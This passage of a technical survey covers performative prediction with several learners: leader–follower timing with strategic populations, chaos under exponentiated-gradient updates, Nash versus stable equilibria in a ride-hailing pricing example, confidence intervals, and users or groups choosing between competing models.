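Their two players are a decision-maker and the population it classifies, so there is only one learner. But the population also adapts gradually, instead of responding at once to each new model. The decision-maker can choose to update more slowly or more quickly than the population. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best evade it. The filter's designer leads and the spammers follow, as in most earlier work on strategic classification. If the designer retrains the filter every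 few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead and the designer follows. The clicks a spammer gets over the week then depend on how the filter changes in response to the new emails, so spammers do best by choosing emails with that response in mind.

Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, then log back on to collect the higher fares.

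In each epoch, or block of time, the slower player moves once and the faster player then updates many times. When the decision-maker is slower, it tries small random changes to its model and judges each by the loss after the population has responded. If that loss is a convex function of the model and epochs are long enough, the decision-maker's average loss approaches the lowest it can achieve as leader. The proven bound on the gap shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T epochs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs. When the decision-maker is faster, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads.

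If the population adjusts by gradient descent on a loss with enough curvature, epochs of a fixed length are sufficient, because the population's memory lets it start each epoch where it finished the last one. If it started afresh every time, the decision-maker's excess loss would grow in proportion to the number of epochs.

Both sides can be better off when the population leads. In one example, a learner fits a linear regression, and the population can shift everyone's features by the same amount, up to size B, to raise the predicted outcomes. A shift of size m adds error to the features, so the best-fitting weights are multiplied by 1/(1 + m²). The population's gain is then proportional to m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. A population that leads therefore shifts by only 1, even if B is larger, while one that follows takes the model as given and shifts by the full B. With B = 2 and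 true weights of length 1, having the population lead instead of the learner lowers the learner's loss beyond unavoidable noise from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises the population's gain from 0.4 to 0.5.

This example depends on a regression without a constant term. If there were a constant term, the learner could use it to subtract a common shift, and the population would gain nothing from the shift whichever side led. The result for logistic regression is more convincing, because in that setting only people with a negative label can shift their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the population leads, whatever the original data. They simulated this case with 100 samples and 50,000 epochs, each with 200 updates by the faster player. When B was 2 and 10% or 50% of people had positive labels, both sides did better if the population led. When 90% had positive labels,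 or when B was 1, the two equilibria coincided.

The population in this model acts as a single player. This matters for the comparison because an individual applicant has almost no effect on the next model and would gain by shifting as far as possible. Stopping at 1 takes coordination, as when the drivers logged off together.

### Small steps and a shared landscape

Learners can also adjust their models gradually instead of refitting completely. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study n learners that do so while forecasting the same outcome y from features x, where

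y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise.

The fixed list θ⁰ gives the effect of the features before anyone makes a forecast. The positive number λᵢ is learner i's influence, and the sum L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is the collective influence. Because of the minus signs, outcomes move against predictions, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. The population has no memory. Each model is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and every learner uses squared error.

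In this setting, the stable equilibrium is also optimal in Piliouras and Yu's sense, meaning it has the lowest total loss across all learners. If a forecast is too high, lowering it also raises the outcome, so both changes narrow the gap between them. Learning and steering therefore move the forecast in the same direction, unlike in the biased coin example.

The learners also share a single landscape. Let A be the matrix of average products of pairs of features. On the current data, the slope of learner i's loss is

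gᵢ = 2A(θᵢ + S) − 2v,

where S = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ and v is a fixed list of numbers. Piliouras and Yu define the function

Φ = S · AS + Σᵢ λᵢ(θᵢ · Aθᵢ) − 2v · S.

The slope of Φ with respect to learner i's model is λᵢgᵢ, so a learner that moves down its own slope also moves down Φ, even without information about the other learners. A function with this property is called a potential function. If no combination of the features is always zero, Φ has a single minimum, which is the stable equilibrium.

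The learners use exponentiated gradient. Each round, learner i multiplies its weight on feature k by exp(−ηgᵢₖ), where gᵢₖ is the slope for that weight, and then rescales all its weights so that they add up to 1. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Weights that start positive stay positive.

Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed set of influences, however large, the models converge to the stable equilibrium if the learning rates are small enough. Every weight must start above zero, and the ratio between the largest and smallest learning rates must stay below a fixed limit. The result also requires two technical conditions, which exclude borderline cases at the equilibrium and ensure that the rule's resting points are isolated from one another.

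The proof starts with infinitely small steps, which follow a smooth path along which Φ always falls. Small finite steps stay close to that path until they are near the equilibrium. There the steps shrink, and so does their gap from the path, so the models converge exactly even though η is constant. Full refitting, by contrast, would multiply an error shared by the models by −L each round if the weights were not limited, and would diverge once L exceeded 1.

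### From convergence to chaos

If η stays fixed and L grows, the steps eventually become too large. Piliouras and Yu analyse this for two features and learners that all start with the same model and use the same η. The models then remain identical, and one number describes them all: the weight p on feature 1, with 1 − p on feature 2. Each round lowers the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) by

2ηs(1 + L)(p − p*),

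where p* is the stable weight and s is the average squared difference between the two features. For a given distance from p*, the size of the step depends on η and L only through the product η(1 + L). Doubling 1 + L therefore has the same effect on the step as doubling the learning rate.

In their simulations, the two features and the noise are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances of 3, 7 and 1, and θ⁰ is zero. This gives s = 10 and p* = 0.7. They ran 100 rounds from p = 0.2 for several values of η and L. With small learning rates the weight converged to 0.7, but with L = 14 and η = 0.05 both the weight and the loss moved chaotically. The same pattern appeared when the learners estimated the slope from 10 or 100 samples per round.

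Near p = 0.7, each round multiplies the error in p by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the weight can settle only if this factor is between −1 and 1.

| L | η | Factor near 0.7 | Long-run behaviour of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Settles at 0.7 almost at once |
| 8 | 0.05 | −0.89 | Settles at 0.7 slowly |
| 9 | 0.05 | −1.10 | Alternates between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.05 | −2.15 | Chaotic |
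| 14 | 0.025 | −0.58 | Settles at 0.7 |

At L = 14 and η = 0.05, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96 over the next six rounds. Starting at 0.201 gives almost the same values for ten rounds, but by round 19 the weight is about 0.56 instead of 0.30. If the weights had no limits, overshooting by a factor of more than 2 would make them diverge. Since p must stay between 0 and 1, they swing back and forth instead.

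Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed η, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic once L is large enough. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly move apart by more than some fixed distance. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), which studies an update of the same form in a game where both players start alike, calls this the most popular definition of chaos. Piliouras and Yu prove their result by finding a path that rises in its first round but is below its starting point two rounds later. A system with such a path has a cycle of length three, and Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a cycle of length three implies Li–Yorke chaos and cycles of every other length.

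The argument requires the stable weight to approach some value other than 1/2 as L grows, so it does not apply to two features with equal variance. Chotibut and colleagues found a similar exception in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), which models drivers choosing between two routes. Chaos occurs for large enough populations unless the equilibrium sends exactly half the drivers along each route.

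Li–Yorke chaos is also a weaker property than its name may suggest, because the set of starting points that behave chaotically can have zero total length. The theorem therefore allows almost every starting weight to lead to a regular cycle. The simulation at L = 14 is better evidence of irregular behaviour from an ordinary start, but only for one combination of features. The forecasting problem is also artificial. Since θ⁰ is zero, the features affect the outcome only through the forecasts, and the most accurate model would give both features zero weight, which is not allowed because the weights must add up to 1.

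### Total influence and the number of learners

Piliouras and Yu point out that their chaos theorem also covers the original setting with a single learner, and their simulations plot the model of one agent. The theorem depends on L, and one learner with an influence of 14 behaves exactly like 14 identical learners with an influence of 1 each. Total influence relative to step size causes the chaos, so, as with the share-price analysts, more learners make it worse only if each adds influence.

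In slides on the work, Piliouras and Yu suggest that more drivers following an app's advice, or more banks using credit scores, could lead to chaos. This is plausible for the drivers, because having more followers increases λ and traffic does move against forecasts. It is doubtful for the banks, because new banks that divide a fixed market would leave L roughly unchanged.

The direction of the feedback is a bigger problem. As in the toy bank, predicting more defaults causes more of them, whereas in the model it causes fewer. The paper's main example, hedge funds that predict prices, has the same problem if funds buy when they expect a rise. Reversing the sign of the feedback changes 1 + L to 1 − L in the formula for the log-odds. When L is above 1, each step then moves p away from 0.7. In the simulated example, a weight that started below 0.7 would go to 0 and one that started above it would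 go to 1, so the outcome would depend on the starting point instead of being chaotic.

When outcomes move against predictions, learners can avoid chaos by taking smaller steps, but how small the steps must be depends on the learners' total influence. At η = 0.05, learners with a total influence of 8 converge, but adding one with an influence of 1 makes them cycle. If one learner noticed the problem and almost stopped updating, it would remove only its own share of L. Piliouras and Yu mention earlier results in which similar rules converge because the learning rate falls over time, and their slides leave open which algorithms or market rules would prevent chaos in general. Mahrous and Di Pietro likewise describe the chaos result as a statement about particular update rules, so it does not show that learners with this much influence must fail. In the routing game, even when learning is chaotic,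 the share of drivers on each route, averaged over time, still converges to the equilibrium.

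## 2022 to 2026: Learners that allow for their own influence on the data

Retraining makes no allowance for how a learner's next model will change its data. To see what this costs, suppose two ride-hailing platforms each add a surcharge to their usual fares. If the surcharges are θ₁ and θ₂ dollars, platform 1 sells

z₁ = 1.2 − 0.4θ₁ + 0.2θ₂

thousand rides a week. Its own surcharge drives riders away, and its rival's surcharge brings some in. The same formula holds for platform 2 with the roles swapped. Each platform earns θz from its surcharge but loses goodwill worth θ²/2, both in thousands of dollars, so its loss is θ²/2 − zθ.

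Raising θ₁ affects platform 1's loss in two ways. With demand held fixed, the slope of the loss is θ₁ − z₁. But each extra dollar also drives away 400 riders who would have paid the surcharge, which adds 0.4θ₁ to the slope. Narang and colleagues split the slope of any learner's true loss in this way, into

Pᵢ + Qᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the slope with the data held fixed and Qᵢ is the effect of learner i's model on its own data. Retraining ignores Qᵢ. If the models are not at the edge of their allowed range, every Pᵢ is zero at a stable equilibrium, and every sum Pᵢ + Qᵢ is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

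The table compares these two outcomes with the social optimum, which minimises the platforms' total loss. Gains are surcharge income minus lost goodwill.

| | Surcharge | Weekly rides per platform | Weekly gain per platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | $1.00 | 1,000 | $500 |
| Nash equilibrium | $0.75 | 1,050 | $506 |
| Social optimum | $0.86 | 1,029 | $514 |

Platforms that retrain charge too much because they ignore the riders they drive away. If platform 1 alone cut its surcharge from $1.00 to 78 cents, its gain would rise to $544. When both platforms allow for their own influence, they end up charging 75 cents, which is too low to maximize their combined gain, because neither counts the riders its surcharge sends to the other.

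A Nash equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than a stable one. If the rival's effect is 0.35 instead of 0.2, each platform gains $653 at the stable equilibrium and $616 at the Nash equilibrium, and they could jointly achieve at most $655 each. Most riders who leave one platform now go to the other, so platforms that ignore these departures act almost as if they had agreed not to compete.

### When the game is monotone

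Let F(X) be the list of all the slopes Pᵢ + Qᵢ when the learners deploy the models X. The game is monotone if, for any two lists of models X and Y,

(F(X) − F(Y)) · (X − Y) ≥ 0.

The game is strongly monotone with constant α if the left-hand side is at least α‖X − Y‖². This is the same condition as in the theorem on joint retraining, except that here the data change with the models. If the allowed models form a closed, bounded and convex set, a strongly monotone game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Small enough steps down the slopes lead toward this equilibrium, by the same geometric argument as for stable models. In games that are not monotone, there is generally no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium.

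Narang and colleagues prove that the game is strongly monotone, with constant (1 − 2ρ)γ, if the combined feedback strength ρ is below 1/2 and the data-effect term is itself monotone. The models affect Qᵢ both by determining the data and by appearing inside the loss. The second condition requires the slopes Qᵢ to be monotone in the models that determine the data, with the models inside the loss held fixed.

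The proof compares the slopes at X and Y. On fixed data, the change in the Pᵢ contributes at least γ‖X − Y‖², and the shift in the data subtracts at most ργ‖X − Y‖². The change in the Qᵢ has one part due to the data, which is never negative by the second condition, and one due to the models inside the loss, which subtracts at most another ργ‖X − Y‖². The total is therefore at least (1 − 2ρ)γ‖X − Y‖².

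These conditions are stricter than the condition for a stable equilibrium, which requires only ρ < 1. The limit of 1/2 cannot be relaxed in general, as the biased coin shows. In that example, γ = 2 and ρ = ε, so (1 − 2ρ)γ equals 2(1 − 2ε). This is the curvature of the performative risk, and it is negative when ε exceeds 1/2.

In other problems the conditions are stricter than necessary. The theorem does not apply to the two platforms in the table, which have γ = 1 and a combined ρ of about 0.63, yet their game is strongly monotone with constant 1.6. Losing riders makes high surcharges increasingly unattractive, which adds curvature, but ρ measures only the size of this effect, and the conditions treat any such effect as weakening monotonicity.

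The second condition can be hard to meet. For a single learner, it is the mixture dominance condition that Ray and colleagues used in their work on populations with memory. It holds automatically for the platforms, because Q₁ is 0.4 times the surcharge in the loss and does not depend on demand.

Election forecasts are a harder case. Narang and colleagues consider platforms that predict a vote margin from features such as past polls. A forecast of a large margin in either direction can discourage people from voting, and readers may consult several platforms. The forecasts shift the margin in a linear way, and each platform uses squared error. For this model, Narang and colleagues derive a simple test of the second condition, which requires rivals' effects to be small compared with a platform's own. If there are n platforms with one parameter each, and a platform's data respond to its own model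 with strength a and to each rival's with strength b, the test is

(n − 1)|b| ≤ |a|.

With six platforms, each rival may therefore have at most a fifth of the platform's own effect.

This test can fail even when the condition it checks is true. Suppose all six platforms forecast the same national margin and influence it equally, so that a = b. The test fails, but the data-effect slopes all come from one bowl-shaped function of the total shift in the margin, so they are monotone for any number of platforms. The condition does fail for two platforms with separate data if each platform's data respond with strength 0.1 to its own forecasts and 0.5 to its rival's.

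### Three ways to reach a Nash equilibrium

Refitting to the latest data gives a learner Pᵢ but no information about Qᵢ. For strongly monotone games, Narang and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ in how they obtain Qᵢ. In the table, τ is the target for the expected squared distance to the Nash equilibrium, and d is the total number of parameters across all learners. The last column omits constant factors and uses d = 22, the value for two platforms that each set prices in 11 places.

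| What each learner needs | Order of rounds | Rounds for d = 22, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss values | d²/τ² | 4,840,000 |
| Its own influence on its data | 1/τ | 100 |
| The form of the response, but not its strength | d/τ | 2,200 |

The first algorithm works like the one that Ray and colleagues used for a learner that has access only to its loss, except that all the learners try small random changes at the same time. A single loss value gives a very noisy estimate of the slope when there are many dimensions, which is why the method is so slow.

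The other two algorithms assume a linear response. Learner i's data are a random draw from a fixed distribution, plus Aᵢ times its own model, plus a similar term for its rivals' models. A learner that knows Aᵢ can calculate an unbiased estimate of Pᵢ + Qᵢ from one observation. It does not need to know how its rivals affect the data, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium takes their models as fixed and the observation already includes their effect.

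The third algorithm, the adaptive gradient method, is for learners that do not know Aᵢ. They estimate it by perturbing their models on purpose. Take the two platforms from the start of the section, with no noise and both surcharges at $1. Platform 1 currently believes that its own surcharge changes demand by −0.2 per dollar and its rival's by 0, when the true effects are −0.4 and 0.2. One round goes as follows:

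1. Both platforms deploy their $1 surcharges, and platform 1 observes a demand of 1.0.
2. Platform 1 estimates its slope. P₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, and its estimate of Q₁ is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, its next surcharge will be 90 cents.
3. Both platforms also deploy randomly perturbed surcharges, say $1.50 and 50 cents. Platform 1's demand falls to 0.7.
4. Platform 1's beliefs predicted a fall of 0.1, but demand fell by 0.3. It corrects each belief in proportion to this error and to the perturbation of the surcharge concerned. With a step size of 0.5, the beliefs become −0.25 and 0.05, both closer to the truth.

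Over many rounds, with shrinking steps, the expected squared error in these beliefs falls as 1/t, and the surcharges approach the Nash equilibrium at the same rate. In Narang and colleagues' simulations, this method was about as fast as the method that is given Aᵢ, so the extra factor of d in its guarantee made little difference.

However, the method requires competitors to perturb their models in the same rounds, and platform 1 must know its rival's perturbation to correct both beliefs. Narang and colleagues assume that deployed models are public, but a company might not want to charge customers random prices so that it and its rivals can learn. Comparing the two demands also relies on the population having no memory. If riders took weeks to react, the difference between 1.0 and 0.7 would partly reflect earlier surcharges.

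A Nash equilibrium is also as hard to verify as a single learner's optimal model. Zhong and colleagues argue that assuming a form for the data's response to the models does not solve this problem, because the form may be wrong. For example, the learners may fit a straight line when demand follows a logistic curve.

### Uber and Lyft in Boston

Narang and colleagues compared the equilibria in a simulated market based on a public Kaggle dataset of Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Each platform chose how much its price would differ from a nominal price in each of eleven locations. The reported results are for rides with a nominal price of $10.

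The experiment is semi-synthetic. The base demand came from real rides, but the response to prices came from a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. A platform's demand fell linearly as its own price increased and rose linearly as its rival's price increased. Prices in one location did not affect demand in another.

Total loss and total revenue were both best at the social optimum, slightly worse at the Nash equilibrium, and worst at the stable equilibrium. The social cost, which is the sum of the two platforms' losses, is negative here because the platforms make gains. The Nash equilibrium achieved 89.9% of the social optimum's total, and the stable equilibrium 82.9%. Narang and colleagues describe the two equilibria as fairly close and leave open how they compare in general. The surcharge example shows that their order can reverse when most riders who leave one platform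 go to the other.

The loss in this experiment measures "revenue" as demand multiplied by the departure from the nominal price, instead of by the price itself, and adds a small penalty on large departures. Under the assumed response, a platform that raised its price from $10 to $11 while its rival's price stayed the same would lose 15% of its riders and take in 6.5% less money. The loss would still count the extra dollar from each remaining rider as a gain. The experiment's percentages therefore compare the equilibria of this game and are weak evidence about what Uber or Lyft would earn.

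A further test included platforms that ignore some of these effects. A completely myopic platform sets prices as if demand never moved from its base level. This is more extreme than retraining, which responds to the demand it observes. When one platform was completely myopic, its better-informed rival earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. In the surcharge example, a myopic platform would charge $1.20, and its rival's gain would rise from $506 to $576 as riders switched.

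A partially myopic platform allows for its own effect on demand but not its rival's. Both platforms then earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. The surcharge example again suggests why. If a platform overlooks the riders it gains from its rival's surcharge, it sets its own surcharge at only 67 cents, which also draws riders away from the rival.

### Confidence intervals

The algorithms described so far return a single set of models, but a bank or a regulator may also want to know how much sampling error could have changed those models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), by Xiang Li and colleagues, gave confidence intervals for a single learner that retrains on samples. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (February 2026), by Zhang, Hou and Zhang, extended this work to several learners and to Nash equilibria.

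Retraining on samples produces two kinds of error. The current sample is finite, and the population is also responding to a model that earlier samples made slightly wrong. For one learner with one parameter, the variance of the estimate in round t is approximately

vₜ = s + j²vₜ₋₁,

where s is the variance due to the current sample and j is how far the next model moves per unit of change in the deployed one. After many rounds, if s and j stay constant, the variance approaches s/(1 − j²).

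For the toy bank, j is 0.5. If it sees 1,000 borrowers per round, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points near the stable prediction of 8%, and inherited error raises this to 0.99. If the bank ignored the inherited error, its nominal 95% intervals would contain the right value 91% of the time, or only 61% of the time if j were 0.9.

With several learners, j becomes a matrix that includes the effects of rivals' models, so one learner's uncertainty depends partly on its rivals' samples. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates in any fixed round are approximately normal when samples are large, and they give a formula for the estimates' covariance. They also show that, under further regularity conditions, no other well-behaved method has a smaller variance in large samples.

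Their theorem keeps the main assumptions for joint retraining, including a combined ρ below 1, and adds some technical ones. The models must lie inside their allowed ranges. The learners must also collect their data independently. This excludes navigation apps that learn from the same traffic, because one unusual day would skew all their data. To calculate an interval's width, the learners must estimate how the data respond to their models. Zhang and colleagues do this by fitting a chosen family of responses, and the width is reliable if that family contains the true response.

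These intervals are for the model that retraining would have produced in round t with unlimited data, which is close to the stable equilibrium only after enough rounds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 as an extension of the 2025 paper, widens the interval to allow for the remaining distance. It treats one learner and estimates the data's response from deliberate changes to the deployed model, without fitting a full description of that response. Its tests include a simulated education programme and a system that learns which language model should answer each question, where the current version determines which answers it can learn from. In these tests, ordinary intervals for a single round often missed the stable model. A separate simulation with stronger feedback confirmed that intervals can be too narrow even after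 repeated retraining if they leave out error inherited from earlier rounds.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations of retraining could not have revealed this problem. They used one learner, 10,000 samples per round and sensitivities of at most 0.2, and the intervals covered their targets about 95% of the time. But when j is 0.2, even intervals that ignore inherited error altogether cover their targets 94.5% of the time.

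To estimate a Nash equilibrium, the learners first deploy models drawn at random from a known distribution and record the resulting data. From a family of possible descriptions of how the data respond to the models, they select the one that best fits what they recorded, then calculate its Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give confidence intervals for this "plug-in" equilibrium. They assume, among other things, that the loss used for fitting is smooth and strongly convex, and that the equilibrium varies smoothly with the fitted response.

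If the family is wrong, more data make the interval narrower around the wrong point. Zhang and colleagues bound the squared distance between the plug-in equilibrium and the true one by the sum, over all learners, of

8Mᵢηᵢ/λᵢ.

Mᵢ is the largest possible loss, λᵢ is the curvature of learner i's risk in its own model, and ηᵢ is the best-fitting response's largest error in the probability of any event. For one learner with M = λ = 1, if that error is one percentage point, the distance is at most 0.28.

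With several learners, this bound can fail because it ignores how strongly each learner's best model depends on the others' models. Suppose two learners choose models between 0 and 10, and each has the loss (θᵢ − 0.999θⱼ − z)²/2, where θⱼ is the rival's model and z is 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Both models are 10 at the true Nash equilibrium. A family that sets the probability to zero is wrong by only one percentage point, but it puts both models at 0. These two outcomes are about 14 apart, while the bound allows only about 3. The gap is so large because a small error in one learner's model shifts the rival's best model, which then shifts the first learner's best model further. A bound for several learners would have to use the monotonicity of the whole game, which is only 0.001 here, although each learner's own curvature is 1.

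The simulations of the plug-in method involve one learner with a single parameter, so they do not test this case. The intervals covered the plug-in optimum about 95% of the time, even when the family was wrong, and were narrower than those from a simpler fitting method. They were narrower because Zhang and colleagues' method makes fuller use of the known distribution the learner draws its trial models from.

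## 2022 to 2026: Several learners and a population that remembers

When several learners serve a population that remembers, each learner's data depend on its own past models and on its rivals'. Let dᵢ be the data that learner i sees now, and suppose that the list d = (d₁, …, dₙ) describes the population fully. Every learner refits to its own data and deploys the result, and learner i's data then become

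Trᵢ(d; θ₁, …, θₙ).

This is the transition map of Brown and colleagues with a list of models in place of a single one.

### Combining the two contraction arguments

The convergence proofs for memory and for several learners both follow two copies of the system and show that the gap between them shrinks. They can be joined. Let wⱼ be the distance between learner j's data in the two copies. Let Cᵢⱼ bound how far learner i's next data move per unit of difference in learner j's present data, with the models held fixed. Let Rᵢⱼ bound how far they move per unit of change in learner j's model. Refitting moves learner j's model by at most (βⱼ/γⱼ)wⱼ, so after one round the gap in learner i's data is at most the sum over j of

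(Cᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼβⱼ/γⱼ) wⱼ.

If the matrix with these entries has a spectral radius below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium. This is because each learner can then be given a positive weight such that the largest weighted gap shrinks by a fixed factor every round, so Banach's theorem applies. Mahrous and Di Pietro use this same last step for populations without memory. With one learner, the condition becomes c + rβ/γ < 1, as before. With no memory, every Cᵢⱼ is zero, which leaves only the terms for the learners' influence on the data.

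The kind of memory determines how much stricter the combined condition is. Suppose the analysts' forecasts each raise a share price by 0.15 per unit, and 30% of the last price also carries over into the next one. Retraining with n analysts then multiplies an error by 0.3 + 0.15n, so at most four analysts can converge, compared with six without the carry-over.

Geometric decay doesn't change the threshold, just as it doesn't for one learner. If a share δ of the population responds each round, a spectral radius of s becomes 1 − δ + δs. Memory can also help more than the matrix implies, because the matrix ignores the direction of each effect. The two navigation apps overshot by a factor of 1.1 when they retrained together. If half the drivers reconsidered their route each day, the factor for the apps' shared error would be only about 0.05.

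No published theorem appears to cover this general case. Farina and Perdomo prove separate results for several learners and for memory, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also treats the two separately. The combined argument is short, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. The condition would be hard to check, however, because n learners produce 2n² effects to bound, and a learner that sees only its own records can mistake a rival's retraining for the population's memory. The condition also fails in one of the most natural cases, where people move to whichever service works best for them.

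### Users who choose between services

In Dean and colleagues' model, the state is how fixed groups of users divide their time among the learners. Let pⱼ be the fraction of its time a group spends with learner j, and L(θⱼ) the group's average loss there. In the paper's main example, the group multiplies each pⱼ by exp(−κL(θⱼ)), where κ sets how fast people move, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Each learner then updates on the data from its new audience, either by taking a gradient step or by refitting completely.

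Suppose two music services, A and B, serve two groups of equal size. A model is a single number, the ideal models for the groups are 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. Group 1 starts with 60% of its listening on A, and group 2 with 60% on B. With κ = 1 and complete refitting, the next five rounds are:

| Round | Group 1's listening on A | A's model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
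| 0 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The two groups end up on separate services, and each group gets a model that suits it perfectly. If group 1 had started with 40% of its listening on A, it would have ended up on B. Near an even split, a small difference in the starting shares grows by half each round, so the process is not a contraction and no argument that relies on contraction could work.

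Dean and colleagues instead track the total loss, the sum of s pⱼL(θⱼ) over all groups and learners. When people move, each group lowers its own average loss with the models fixed. When the learners update, each lowers the average loss of its audience with the audience fixed. Neither step can raise the total. The argument covers any mixture of update rules with these two properties, even if not everyone updates in every round. A single learner's loss can still rise because its audience changes.

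In their model, the users move first and the learners then respond to their new audiences. This turn-taking matters. Suppose service A suits group 2, service B suits group 1, and each group is using the wrong service. If all the users switch before the services refit, the loss drops to zero at once. If they switch at the same moment as the services refit to their old audiences, everyone is mismatched again, and this can go on forever.

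The total loss also explains why groups separate. For fixed models, the total is a linear function of how people divide their time. If the learners always use the best models for their audiences, the total is the lowest of many linear functions, so it is concave, like an upturned bowl. A concave function has its minima at the corners of the set of possible divisions, where each group spends all its time with one learner. Such a split is stable if every group strictly prefers its own learner. A group can stably divide its time among several learners only if each of them is already ideal for it, and an arbitrarily small change in the losses can end that arrangement.

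These results identify the points that attract nearby starting states. They do not give a rate of convergence or show that every starting state leads to such a point. Dean and colleagues also state that the total loss falls strictly until it reaches a local minimum, but this needs an exception for an exact 50–50 split in the music example. There, both services use the model 0.5 and nothing changes, although the slightest imbalance would lead to a lower loss.

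A stable split can be far from the best one. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population, with ideal models 0, 1 and 6, and loss is the squared distance from a group's ideal model. Two services do best by serving the two large groups with the model 0.5 and the small group with 6, for a total loss of 0.225. But if one service starts with the first group and the other with the remaining two, their models are 0 and about 1.9. No group would gain by switching, and the total loss is about 2.05, nine times as high. Dean and colleagues use a similar example to show that the ratio of a stable split's loss to the lowest possible loss has no upper limit. For this loss, finding the best split is the same problem as k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around a few centres and is computationally hard in general.

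More competition helps on average. If a service splits into two identical halves and some of its users were not ideally served, the new state is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to a lower total loss. In a simulation that began with 50 groups and two learners, repeated splits reduced the total loss, although some groups were worse off after a new learner arrived. Another simulation combined 2018 California census data with an assumed rule for how people change services. Three learners predicted commuting times for six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population. The learners started with nearly equal shares of every group, and each group ended up with a single learner.

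When learners separate, the total loss leaves out each learner's errors on users who choose another learner. In the music example, each service ends with no loss on its own listeners and a loss of 1 on everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) studies learners that take one gradient step whenever a user chooses them. They converge to stationary points, where the average slope is zero, but a learner there can predict well for its own users and arbitrarily badly for the whole population. It gets no data from the people it predicts badly for, so ordinary retraining does not lead it to improve for them.

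### Groups that compete for one learner's attention

If there is only one service, people who are badly served can only leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies this case with one learner and several groups of users. It therefore belongs with the results on a single learner and a population with memory. The players in these games are the groups, and the state is each group's share of the users. The learner trains on the present mix, and groups that receive more accurate predictions then grow at the expense of the others.

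Suppose first that the learner never retrains, and its classifier is right 90% of the time for group A and 80% for group B. The replicator rule multiplies each group's share by its accuracy and then rescales, so the ratio of A to B rises by 12.5% each round. If the groups start with equal shares, A makes up about 91% of users after 20 rounds. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, although the classifier is unchanged, because group B makes up a smaller share of users. In the long run, only the most accurately served group remains.

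Retraining does not prevent this, even if the learner always finds the most accurate classifier available. A fixed classifier's overall accuracy is linear in the groups' shares, so the accuracy of the best classifier is the maximum of many linear functions. It is therefore convex, with its maxima at the corners, where one group makes up the whole population. Dean and colleagues' proof uses the same geometry, but at its corners each group settles with one learner. Several groups can be in equilibrium together, but any small disturbance starts to drive one of them out. Which group survives can depend on the starting mix.

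Groups can coexist stably when the learner is imperfect. Saig and Rosenfeld prove this for two standard methods:

- A support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary, minimises a convenient substitute for the error rate. With regularisation, this can bias it against whichever class is rarer. If the rare class in one group is the common class in the other, the biases cancel when both groups are present, so each group benefits from the other.
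- A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, including any wrong labels. If each group's common class has noisy labels, training on one group alone can give better predictions for the other, which helps whichever group is smaller.

A learner that knows the groups' shares can also stabilise a mix deliberately. If it wants two equal groups and one has grown to 60%, it trains as if that group made up 40%. This reverses the pull away from the equilibrium, but the learner must know who belongs to which group and which mix is an equilibrium.

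Saig and Rosenfeld trained real neural networks but simulated the growth of the groups. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, with the original images as one group and their mirror images as the other. Accuracy was 93.5% with an equal mix and 92.6% with either group alone, but the equal mix was unstable until they reweighted the training data. The other test used handwritten digits, with mostly even digits in one group and mostly odd digits in the other. They changed a fifth of the labels in each group's common classes. The groups coexisted stably at an accuracy of 80.4%, where perfect recognition would have scored 84%. The theory describes where the groups' shares end up, but not how long that takes. It also assumes that nothing else brings new members into a shrinking group.

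### Policies that change the game

Other work replaces predictive models with policies for choosing actions. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, and their actions determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next situation. Each agent's policy gives the probability of every action in every situation. In a performative Markov game, the deployed policies also change the rewards and probabilities that follow from given actions. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI assistants that change their users' preferences, which competing assistants can then exploit.

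The situation in such a game, usually called its state, changes as the agents act, but it is not memory in the sense used for performative prediction. The rules depend only on the policies currently deployed, so deploying the same policies again gives the same game, whatever the agents did before. These results therefore add a state within each deployment to the memoryless setting with several learners.

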